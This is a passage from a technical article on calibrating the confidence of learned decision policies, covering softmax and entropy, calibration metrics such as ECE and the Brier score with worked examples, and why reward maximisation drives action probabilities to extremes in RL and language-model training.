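# Calibrating the confidence of learned decision policies, and when stochastic or set-valued policies help

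## What a policy's probabilities mean, and what it would be for them to be calibrated

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each available action. The agent may be a chess program, a robot arm, a system that recommends treatments to a doctor, or a language model that writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network trained on data. It may learn by copying demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of actions that led to reward.

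Learned policies often put nearly all their probability on one action, including when that action is wrong. Calibration means that confidence matches frequency, so events with a confidence of 80% should happen 80% of the time. A policy's probabilities, by themselves, only specify how to choose an action. Before we can call a policy overconfident or try to calibrate it, we therefore need to specify which event its probabilities are supposed to predict.

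### The decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives navigation as its simplest example. The state is the agent's location, the four actions are steps north, south, east and west, and the reward is 0 until the agent reaches its goal and 1 when it does. For a conversational agent that books trips, the state can be the transcript so far, the action can be the agent's next statement, and the reward can depend on whether the trip was booked.

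The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Averaging Q over the policy's own action probabilities gives the state value V(s), and the advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). In the navigation example, a state d steps from the goal has value γ^d under the best policy. With γ = 0.9 and three steps to go, that is 0.73. A step in the wrong direction, followed by the shortest path to the goal, has an action value of 0.59, so its advantage is −0.14.

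### From logits to probabilities

A network that chooses among a fixed list of actions outputs one real number per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ_b exp(z_b / T)

Here T is the temperature, a positive number that is 1 by default. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 2 the same logits give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and at T = 0.5 they give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Changing T never changes the order of the actions. As T approaches zero, the softmax becomes a hard choice of the top option, as *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) notes for classifiers. At a given T, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and at T = 1 a difference of 9.2 puts 99.99% on one of two actions.

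When actions are continuous, such as the angle to turn a robot joint, the network typically outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian (a bell curve) instead of a logit for each action, and the agent samples its action from that Gaussian. A small standard deviation concentrates probability near the mean, much as a large logit difference concentrates it on one action in the discrete case.

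Policy entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are. For a discrete policy it is H = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), which is zero when one action has probability 1 and largest when all actions are equally likely. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calculates an entropy of about 1.03 for probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and about 0.64 for 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With two actions the maximum is 0.69, and probabilities of 99.99% and 0.01% give an entropy of 0.001. For a Gaussian policy the entropy is ½ + ½ ln(2π) + ln σ, which depends only on the standard deviation σ. It can be negative, and it falls without limit as σ approaches zero.

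An agent can act on these probabilities by sampling an action from them or by taking the most probable action, called the greedy action. The choice between the two methods matters a good deal when the greedy action has a probability of 51%, but hardly at all when it has a probability of 99.99%.

### When certainty is correct

A deterministic policy gives one action probability 1 in every state. By a theorem that goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, every Markov decision process of a certain kind has a deterministic policy that no other policy beats, from any starting state. The competition includes policies that randomise and policies that remember the whole history. The version proved in *Reinforcement Learning* needs these conditions:

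- the agent observes the full state;
- transition probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action;
- the states are finite or countable in number, and the actions finite;
- rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1;
- the aim is to maximise expected return, with no side constraints.

The proof uses the fact that an average cannot exceed the largest of the values averaged. Because the process is Markov, the best return still available from the next state does not depend on how the agent got there. Each action therefore has a single best achievable value, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted best value of whatever state follows. A random choice among actions gives a weighted average of these values, so an agent that always takes an action with the largest value does at least as well as one that mixes. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024)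 restates a 1996 result of Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre that gives the same conclusion for more general processes under further assumptions.

The theorem guarantees that a deterministic optimal policy exists, but to follow one the agent must also know the process, or at least which action has the largest value in each state. Where two actions tie, any mixture of them is optimal too. The theorem also depends on its conditions. Random choice can be better when the goal is hidden or an adversary sets the rewards (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*), or when the agent must also respect constraints (*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, 2018).

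Under those conditions, though, a perfect training run may well produce a policy that is certain everywhere, so an auditor cannot tell from an action probability of 99.99% alone whether anything is wrong.

### Calibration needs a named event

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define calibration for robot policies that take in images and instructions. Let C be the robot's reported confidence, and let Y be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The robot is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c. For example, a calibrated robot succeeds on 80% of the trials where it reports 80% confidence.

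That definition depends on which event Y is. For a classifier, the obvious event is that the prediction matches the input's label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) studied this setting and reported that miscalibration in modern networks could worsen even as their classification error fell. Imitation learning is close to this setting. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training maximises the likelihood of the expert's action in each recorded state, as *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) explains. The natural event for an action's probability is then that the expert would take that action in that state, though the expert may be wrong.

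Reinforcement learning provides no such label. It trains the policy to maximize return, and the resulting probabilities describe how often the agent will choose each action. As forecasts of the agent's own behaviour, they are perfectly calibrated whenever the agent samples from them, but they don't indicate whether an action is likely to be a mistake.

Even within one system, the probabilities of different actions may need to be calibrated against different events. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a controller with three actions: trust, fallback and expand. Trust and fallback end the process with an answer, so their event is that the answer succeeds. Expand continues the reasoning, and its event is success after one more step. The raw scores need not be comparable across actions, and the method fits a separate calibration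 map for each one.

### Four quantities that one number can hide

Suppose a robot can pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim. A successful pick-up earns 2 points, and either grip succeeds 60% of the time, so each earns 1.20 points on average before a time penalty of 0.20 for the handle and 0.21 for the rim. The estimated action values are therefore 1.00 and 0.99. After training, the policy chooses the handle 99.99% of the time. But the robot has tried each grip only a limited number of times, and the data make it just 55% likely that the handle is the better choice.

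| Quantity | Handle | Rim | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action probability | 99.99% | 0.01% | How often the policy makes this choice |
| Probability of being the best action | 55% | 45% | Whether the other grip has a lower expected return |
| Probability of task success | 60% | 60% | Whether the robot picks up the cup |
| Action value | 1.00 | 0.99 | Expected return; the gap is 0.01 |

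All of these can be correct at once. The 99.99% is wrong only if someone reads it as one of the other quantities. It is 40 percentage points too high as a probability of success, and 45 points too high as a probability that the handle is best. It also doesn't measure how much worse the other choice would be. If the rim grip tended to break the cup and had a value of −4.00, the policy might still choose the handle 99.99% of the time, but each choice of the rim would lose 500 times as much value.

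Forcing the numbers to agree would not help either. The two success probabilities add up to 120%, but action probabilities must add up to 100%. If the robot instead chose each grip with the probability that it is best, 55% and 45%, its expected return would fall from 1.00 to 0.9955, a small loss with no benefit on this pick-up.

*Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) defines the probability that an action is best as the total posterior probability of all the cases in which its value is higher than every other action's. The posterior is the probability distribution over possible sets of action values after seeing the data. Some work on reinforcement learning treats a policy's probabilities as if they were these posterior probabilities. In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) object that the popular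 version of this approach derives the probability of optimality from the size of the reward and ignores the agent's uncertainty, so its "posteriors" can be arbitrarily far from the true ones.

Their own example also shows that a good policy need not match the true posterior. An agent starts at one end of a chain of states. At each state it can leave for a reward of zero or move one step along for a tiny penalty. The far end holds a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent learns which by reaching it once. Moving along is therefore the best first action with probability 50%. Yet the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the best expected result given the agent's beliefs, moves along with probability 1, because the value of learning the reward outweighs the penalties for getting there. It reaches the end in the first episode. A policy that moves along with probability 50%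 at every state needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

The probability a policy gives its actions can be far above or far below its measured success rate. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a model gave an average probability of 0.97 to the tokens naming the piece it placed in a shared task, but accuracy was 53%. Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, found the reverse in a small experiment with 240 episodes and a single language model. Two learned controllers each picked one of 729 ways to set up the model for a task. The chosen option had an average probability of 0.0014 under both, yet the tasks succeeded 64% and 58% of the time. The probabilities were this low because the 729 options had nearly equal scores, which gives each a probability of about 1/729, or 0.0014, however easy the task is.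 A rule that called a human whenever this probability was low would have called one on essentially every episode.

An action probability can still carry some information about success. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of a robot's selected action tokens and use the average to estimate the robot's chance of completing the task. They reason that a policy tends to give high probabilities in familiar states, where it also tends to do well, and they treat this as a hypothesis to test on robot trials.

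### Ignorance and chance

The 55% and the 60% in the cup example reflect different kinds of uncertainty. The 55% reflects uncertainty from limited data (epistemic uncertainty), which more data would reduce. If the uncertainty about the gap in value is roughly normal, a 55% chance that the handle is better implies a standard deviation of about 0.08 points, eight times the gap itself. If the true gap is 0.01, the robot would need about 250 times as much data to reduce the standard deviation to half the gap, and could then be fairly sure which option is better. The 60% mostly reflects chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty), such as a wet cup or a gripper that slips. More trials would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 60%.

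Policy entropy does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. It is nearly zero in the cup example, although both kinds are large. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) classes the entropy of a single robot policy as a mainly aleatoric measure, and disagreement between two separately trained policies as an epistemic one. It then measures each score's rank correlation with failure across tasks, where 1 means that the score orders the tasks perfectly. The best disagreement score reached 0.75, and the best entropy-based score 0.43. But another disagreement score reached only 0.37, and a third type of score, which needs just one policy, reached 0.77. The results also come from only three training seeds.

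Epistemic uncertainty also weakens the case for certainty, because that case assumes the agent knows the process. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. A hand-drawn map shows exactly where they are, so the task is formally fully observed. But the robot learned to read maps from a handful of zoos and will misread some new ones, so the location is partly hidden from the robot. Looking through the windows of each enclosure finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo, so it is the better strategy if the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly. Training never reveals when this strategy would be better, because the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly.

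### The decisions to make

Anyone who trains or deploys a policy must first define the event they care about and measure how far the policy's confidence is from how often that event occurs. If the gap is large, they need to find the cause, since pressure from the reward, overfitting and noise require different remedies. During training, they can add an entropy term to keep the probabilities from collapsing, though this has drawbacks. At deployment, they must decide whether the agent samples its actions or takes the greedy one. They can also leave the actions unchanged and recalibrate a separate confidence score or, with a language model, train the model to state its own confidence. When the data don't justify choosing a single action, the policy can return a set of near-optimal actions for a person or another program to choose from. This set may or may not come with a guarantee on how often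 it contains an acceptable action.

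## Measuring whether a policy is overconfident

A policy is overconfident about an event if its confidence is higher than the frequency with which the event happens. An auditor has to run many episodes to measure this, because a single episode shows only whether the event happened, such as whether a robot picked up a cup or dropped it. The auditor then groups episodes with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with how often the event happened in that group.

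### Choosing the event, the score and the episodes

The auditor first needs a rule for deciding whether the event happened, including in awkward cases such as an agent that runs out of time without answering. The auditor then chooses which number to use as confidence. For a robot, one option is the average of its action-token probabilities, and Zollo and Zemel also list the minimum, the maximum and a learned combination. *VLAConf* (2026) instead derives confidence from the internal features of a frozen robot model, so it also works for policies with continuous actions. For language models, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of confidence: the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, a confidence score written in the model's output, and the agreement among several sampled answers.

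Whether a model looks overconfident can depend on how its token probabilities are combined into a confidence score. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99. The average of these probabilities is 0.99, but their product is about 0.13. If such answers are right 70% of the time, the model looks overconfident by 29 percentage points when scored by the average and underconfident by 57 when scored by the product.

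The test should use episodes the policy did not train on, because it may succeed more often on familiar situations. The episodes should also resemble the tasks the policy will face, and the agent should choose actions as it will in deployment, since the same network can have different success rates under sampling and greedy choice. If the confidence score also controls when the agent stops or asks for help, it affects which outcomes the auditor sees. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) advises switching off that control during the test or correcting for the selection.

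### A worked example

Suppose an agent completes 100 fresh episodes and reports one of two confidence levels in each.

| Confidence | Episodes | Successes | Success rate | Confidence minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 42 | 70% | +0.25 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 24 | 60% | +0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots the success rate of each group against its confidence. If a policy is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here both points fall below the diagonal, so the policy is overconfident, and the point for 0.95 is much further below than the other.

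Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It averages the absolute gaps, weighting each group, or bin, by its share of the episodes:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |success rate_m − confidence_m| = 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17

Confidence scores usually take many values, so the auditor must choose how to bin them. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of episodes. Lin and colleagues warn that this choice and the number of bins can change which method scores best.

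ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Ma and colleagues also report positive calibration error (PCE), which adds up only the bins where confidence exceeds the success rate. In the example, PCE is also 0.17. If 32 of the 40 episodes with confidence 0.65 had succeeded, the agent would have been underconfident in that bin, ECE would have been 0.21, and PCE would have been 0.15. Both measures still depend on accuracy, so they can fall when the agent gets better at the task even if its confidence stays the same.

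The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and the agent in the example scores about 0.26. Giving every episode in the example a confidence of 0.66, the overall success rate, results in an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.224. This constant forecast beats the agent on both measures, even though it doesn't distinguish episodes that succeed from those that fail.

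AUROC measures how well confidence separates successful episodes from failed ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. The constant forecast scores 0.50, the same as guessing, and the agent scores 0.55. The agent's confidence carries a little information about success, but its miscalibration raises the Brier score far more than that information lowers it. Replacing confidences of 0.95 with 0.70 and 0.65 with 0.60 would reduce the Brier score to 0.222, just below the constant forecast's, and leave AUROC at 0.55.

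Some miscalibration can be acceptable if the score is more informative. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives an example in which it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always predicts 50% and is perfectly calibrated. Another predicts 100% on 99% of rainy days and 0% on 99% of dry days. On the remaining days it predicts 49% when the true rate is 51%, or the reverse. Its forecasts are slightly miscalibrated, but someone who acts on them never does worse on average than someone who acts on the constant forecast, whatever the decision.

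Reporting the negative log-likelihood also helps for policies that are nearly certain. It is −ln c for a success at confidence c and −ln(1 − c) for a failure, so a failed episode scores 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95 and 9.2 at 0.9999. Under the Brier score, the same failures score 0.90 and almost exactly 1, the maximum for one episode.

### How sure the auditor can be

With 60 episodes, a success rate of 70% has a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 82%. This excludes the agent's reported confidence of 0.95, so the agent is almost certainly overconfident at that level. With 40 episodes, a success rate of 60% has an interval of roughly 45% to 75%, which includes the reported 0.65, so the data don't establish overconfidence there. The auditor would need about 320 episodes in the 0.95 bin alone to narrow its interval to five points either side of 70%.

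ECE needs particular care because random gaps between confidence and success rate increase it, whichever direction they go. A perfectly calibrated agent with the same two confidence levels and numbers of episodes would still have an average ECE of about 0.04. The value of 0.17 is well above this, but an ECE of 0.05 would have been very little evidence of miscalibration.

Refuting extreme confidence can take far fewer episodes than confirming it. Suppose an agent reports a 99.99% chance of success and its episodes are independent. If that figure is correct, two failures in 100 episodes would happen in only about one in 20,000 such tests. But even if the agent succeeds every time, an auditor needs about 30,000 episodes to be 95% sure that the failure rate is no higher than 0.01%.

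### What changes when an episode has many steps

A policy may choose thousands of actions in one episode, but if the event being predicted is the success of the whole episode, all its steps share one outcome. A confidence interval that counts 10 episodes of 100 steps as 1,000 independent observations will therefore be much too narrow. Lin and colleagues instead resample whole episodes and repeat the calculation on each new sample to see how much the result varies.

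Calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration for the episode either. In an example from the same survey, one coin flip decides the outcome of both steps in an episode. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25 for the episode. But the episode succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

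Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps gives the chance of finishing an episode if each probability is conditional on success at all earlier steps and a failed step ruins the episode. A 2% chance of failure at each of 50 steps leaves a 36% chance of finishing, so an agent can be right to be 98% confident in each step and still be more likely to fail than finish. Many agents can retry a failed step, however, so the product may underestimate their chance of finishing.

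The auditor must also decide when to measure the policy's confidence. Zollo and Zemel mainly measure it before the robot's first action, when a person can still call off a risky attempt. A later measurement can use more evidence but leaves less time to intervene.

Lin and colleagues show that calibration can depend heavily on when confidence is measured. They gave 300 questions to an agent that could search for articles and take at most six steps. The agent was built on Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024, and at every step it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. Across all 954 readings, the ECE was 0.125. But average confidence was 0.166 below the success rate at the first step and 0.320 above it at the sixth, so the overall figure combined early underconfidence with later overconfidence.

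This appears to have happened because the mix of episodes changed while average stated confidence fell only slightly, from about 0.49 at the first step to 0.45 at the sixth. Most episodes ended after three steps, and 77% of those succeeded. Only 15 lasted six steps, and 13% of those succeeded. A single correction fitted to all the readings reduced the ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

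An auditor should therefore report the gap, with its sign, at several points in the episode, and could also check whether the agent's confidence is more accurate than a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far. In the survey's repeat of the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model, the stated probabilities had a Brier score about 0.05 worse than that forecast's.

### Entropy and actions with the same effect

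Policy entropy is much easier to obtain than these scores because it requires no outcomes, but it cannot measure calibration on its own. In the cup example, it was nearly zero even though 40% of attempts failed. Developers often log entropy during training and treat a low value as a sign of collapse, or a high one as a sign that the policy hasn't converged.

Entropy can be a misleading measure of how settled the agent's behaviour is. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) studied agents on eight games from ProcGen, a benchmark of simple video games with automatically generated levels. Every game offers 15 actions, so the maximum entropy is ln 15, or 2.71. In many games, several of these actions do the same thing. In miner, for example, three actions move the player left. A policy that always moves left but picks among the three at random has an entropy of 1.10,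 although its behaviour is completely predictable.

To find such duplicates, Keshari copied 400 states from each game and tried every action from each copy. Actions counted as equivalent if they led to the same images, rewards and episode endings over five steps. The games had between 4 and 11 distinct actions, and 32 to 66% of the raw entropy came from actions with identical effects. Summing the probabilities of equivalent actions in each state removes this part of the entropy.

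| Game | Raw entropy | Entropy after merging | Share on equivalent actions | Clearly better than random play on new levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.79 | 1.12 | 37% | Yes |
| fruitbot | 2.08 | 0.70 | 66% | Yes |
| miner | 2.08 | 0.72 | 66% | Yes |
| coinrun | 2.26 | 0.93 | 59% | Yes |
| heist | 2.57 | 1.69 | 34% | No |

Merging also changes how the games rank by entropy: starpilot has the lowest raw entropy of the eight games, but fruitbot, miner and coinrun are lower after merging. Fruitbot's raw entropy corresponds to choosing evenly among eight actions, and its merged entropy to choosing evenly between two. Someone monitoring raw entropy for collapse could miss how far the policy had already narrowed its behaviour.

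Raw entropy can also make a policy look less settled than it is. With a cut-off of 2.0, it flagged six of the eight policies as unsettled, but four of those six clearly beat random play when they sampled their actions on new levels. Merging equivalent actions in each state left only two policies above a corresponding cut-off. Keshari chose the cut-offs, and a different way of merging left three policies above the cut-off, so the exact counts matter less than the size of the change. The test for equivalence could also miss effects that take more than five steps to appear.

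Measured entropy also depends on which states are used. For a starpilot policy trained for longer, entropy was 2.15 on the first 1,024 states of the evaluation and 1.58 on a sample from all the states the policy visited.

### Entropy and accuracy in language models

Language models have a similar problem, since many wordings can express the same answer. A fall in their entropy can also be good or bad. Suppose a model solves a maths problem by one of four routes, each with probability 25%, and two of the routes are correct. The entropy is 1.39 nats. If training removes two routes and leaves the other two equally likely, entropy falls to 0.69 nats. Accuracy rises from 50% to 100% if both removed routes were wrong, but stays at 50% if only one was.

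Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate these cases with a method they call reward-conditioned entropy allocation (RCEA). Let Y be the model's full answer, let R be 1 if the answer passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of passing. The entropy of the answer then splits exactly:

H(Y) = H(R) + p · H(Y | R = 1) + (1 − p) · H(Y | R = 0)

The three entropy terms are uncertainty about whether an answer passes, variety among answers that pass, and variety among answers that fail. In the example, only variety among passing answers remains if training removes both wrong routes, while only uncertainty about passing remains if it removes one correct route and one wrong route.

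Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on rewards from an automatic check of its answers. A comparison of six versions of RLVR on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters found no stable link between entropy and accuracy. The version with the best average accuracy on five maths tests was different at each size, and the ranking by accuracy didn't follow the ranking by entropy.

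That finding alone is fairly weak evidence. Each version had only one training run per model, and some of the tests are so small that one question is worth about three percentage points, so chance could easily change the ranking of methods of similar quality. A version called GTPO gives a stronger reason to distrust entropy. Its entropy fell close to zero early in training, yet accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger one.

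However, GTPO training reduced the share of those problems on which the smaller model found at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, from 92.8% to 85.6%. At both sizes, the GTPO version also kept the fewest distinct correct strategies. Versions that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems in 64 attempts, though the comparison has only five or six data points at each size.

For all 12 models that Yu and colleagues compared, failed answers had higher average token entropy than successful answers to the same questions, and the difference was statistically clear for 10. Entropy may therefore help identify doubtful answers from one model, even if it's a poor guide to which training method gives the better model. Using it as a confidence score would still require testing it against outcomes.

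### What a claim of overconfidence must state

Anyone who says that a policy is overconfident should state:

- the event, and the rule for deciding whether it happened;
- the score they read as confidence, and the point in the episode at which they read it;
- which tasks the episodes came from, how many there were, and whether the agent sampled its actions or took the greedy one;
- the gap and its direction, the choice of bins, and an interval that treats each episode as one observation;
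- how the score compares with a constant forecast, and whether it can tell successes from failures.

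## Why maximising reward drives action probabilities to extremes

In the cup example, the handle was 55% likely to be the better grip, yet the robot did best on average by choosing it every time. A forecaster scored by log-likelihood would do best by stating 55%. Reinforcement learning instead trains the probability of choosing the handle. The reward depends on what the robot does, not on the probability it gave that action, so the reward doesn't keep that probability at 55%.

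### The objective favours the extremes

For a single decision, expected reward is the sum of each action's probability times its reward:

J = Σ π(a) r(a)

The expected reward, J, is linear in the action probabilities. If two actions earn 1.0 and 0.9, and p is the probability of choosing the better one, then J = 0.9 + 0.1p. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.001 to J whether p starts at 50% or 99%, so J is highest only at p = 1. With more actions, a linear function still reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one action has probability 1. For decisions over many steps, the theorem on deterministic policies gives the same conclusion under its conditions.

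When a question has several correct answers, a policy can reach the highest possible accuracy without putting all its probability on one of them. If two answers both pass the check, for example, a policy that gives each of them 50% passes every time. Ma and colleagues state in a proposition that, without entropy regularisation, any policy with the highest possible accuracy puts probability 1 on a single correct answer, which is false in such cases. In their detailed proof, they acknowledge that every distribution over correct answers is equally good, and they reach the single-answer conclusion only for optima at the corners of the probability simplex, where one answer has probability 1.

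The objective therefore explains why worse actions lose probability, but not why one correct answer takes probability from another. The latter depends on how training changes the policy.

### How each update moves the logits

Training adjusts the logits in small steps. Raising the logit of action a increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and reduces every other probability π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the gradient of expected reward:

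∂J/∂z_a = π(a) · (r(a) − J) = π(a) · A(a)

The plain softmax gradient changes each action's logit by η times the action's probability times its advantage, where η is the step size. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) compare this with the natural policy gradient, which they describe as the prototype for common algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For a single decision, the natural gradient adds η · r(a) to each logit, where r(a) is the action's reward. This multiplies each action's probability by exp(η · r(a)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

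With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 again, even odds at the start and a step size of 1, the natural gradient increases the log-odds (the difference between the two logits) by 0.1 at every step. The plain gradient increases them by 0.2p(1 − p), which is 0.05 at first and shrinks as p approaches 1.

| Steps | Probability of the better action, plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
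| 10 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.99995 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The plain gradient needs about 110,000 steps to reach 0.99995. But neither update stops, because the better action has a positive advantage as long as the other has any probability.

Under the natural gradient, the log-odds after training equal their initial value plus the product of the reward gap, the step size and the number of steps. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.99, the policy would also reach 0.99995, but after 1,000 steps instead of 100. A probability of 0.99995 could therefore result from a large reward gap and a short run or a small gap and a long run. The later steps, from 0.99 to 0.99995, add less than 0.001 to the expected reward but make the worse action about 200 times rarer.

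These figures assume exact gradients and a separate logit for each action. Real training estimates gradients from samples and updates weights shared across many situations, so its progress is less regular.

### When entropy falls

In the two-reward example, the better action starts level with the other. If it starts behind, entropy first rises as the two probabilities approach each other, and then falls. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a general rule for the direction, adapting an earlier derivation. For a small update, the change in entropy in one state is approximately

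ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), Δz_a)

where the covariance is over actions drawn from the policy. Entropy falls if the update raises the logits of actions that are already probable, and rises if it raises the logits of rare ones. Under the natural gradient, Δz_a can be replaced by η · A(a), and under the plain gradient by η · π(a) · A(a).

Suppose the better action in the example has a probability of 73%. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then 0.020, so the next natural-gradient step at η = 1 reduces entropy by about 0.020 nats, from 0.58 to 0.56. If the better action has a probability of 27%, the covariance is −0.020 and entropy rises by about the same amount.

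A language model usually starts reinforcement learning with some skill, so its more probable answers tend to be better than its rare ones, which makes the covariance positive from the start. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths or coding problems with automatic checks. They added no term to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%.

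They tested the law directly on Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, an RLVR algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same question. They treated each whole answer as one action and tracked the covariance and the fall in entropy at each step. Both were large early in training and then levelled off, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was higher on questions the model found easier. They describe the two as matching exactly, but the curves only show similar trends. The derivation assumes a separate logit for every action in every state, which isn't true of a language model, so even similar trends are informative.

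An intervention gives better evidence of cause. In the first training step, the covariance term averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Cui and colleagues therefore penalised changes to the policy only on the tokens with the highest covariance, which were 0.2% of tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Entropy under this method stayed more than ten times higher than the level at which entropy under ordinary GRPO had plateaued. Average accuracy on seven maths tests rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the larger.

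The same experiments produced a formula relating accuracy R to entropy H: R = −a · exp(H) + b, with a and b fitted to each model and dataset. When fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, it predicted final accuracy with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points in maths and 1.9 in coding. If the formula holds, accuracy cannot rise above b − a, the value at zero entropy. The authors caution that other models and training data have shown different patterns. They also found no relationship between entropy and accuracy once they controlled entropy directly, which agrees with the weak link that Yu and colleagues found across versions of RLVR. The formula is best read as a description of runs in which entropy is not directly controlled.

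### How a policy becomes certain of the wrong action

With exact gradients, both updates in the two-reward example converge to the better action. But an agent that learns from its own experience sees only the reward of the action it takes, and it chooses that action using its current policy. If it stops trying the better action early on, it may never correct the mistake.

Mei and colleagues study the case where the agent samples one action per step and divides its reward by the action's probability, which makes the estimate correct on average. Suppose an agent using the natural gradient starts with even odds and happens to take the worse action, which has a reward of 0.9. Its estimated reward is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so its logit rises by 1.8 and its probability jumps to 86%. If the agent keeps taking this action, the probability rises to 95%, then 98%, and continues to grow. Multiplying these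 probabilities, including the initial 50%, gives a chance of about 39% that the agent never tries the better action. A smaller step size makes such a run less likely, but Mei and colleagues prove that this method always has some chance of settling on a worse action.

The committal rate measures how fast an algorithm concentrates probability on one action a if the agent draws a at every step, forever. It is the largest power α for which the total probability of all other actions shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the step number. The rate is 1 for the plain softmax gradient and infinite for the natural gradient, where the remaining probability shrinks exponentially.

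An algorithm can be sure of finding the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. To see why, suppose the chance of trying another action is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. The chance of not trying another action in N steps is then 1/(N + 1), which goes to zero, so the agent will eventually try one. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 50% chance of never trying another action.

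An algorithm that can tell good actions from bad ones only by sampling them therefore has to trade speed against safety. If it is certain to reach the best action, its error can shrink no faster than 1/t, and learning faster than that risks permanent failure. The theorem behind this has two technical conditions, one of which is that the algorithm commits equally fast to the best action and at least one other. A committal rate of 1 or less does not guarantee success, since an algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of zero.

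Mei and colleagues suggest that this explains why algorithms like PPO can give very different results with different random seeds. That is plausible, but their proofs cover only the simpler updates with noise-free rewards, and PPO also limits the size of each policy change. They also show that keeping the best of several independent runs reduces the risk. If each run has a 39% chance of failing, the chance that five runs all fail is less than 1%.

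In a failed run, the policy ends up assigning one action a probability near 1 because it has stopped collecting evidence about the alternatives. The final probability looks the same as in a successful run.

### How one correct answer drives out another

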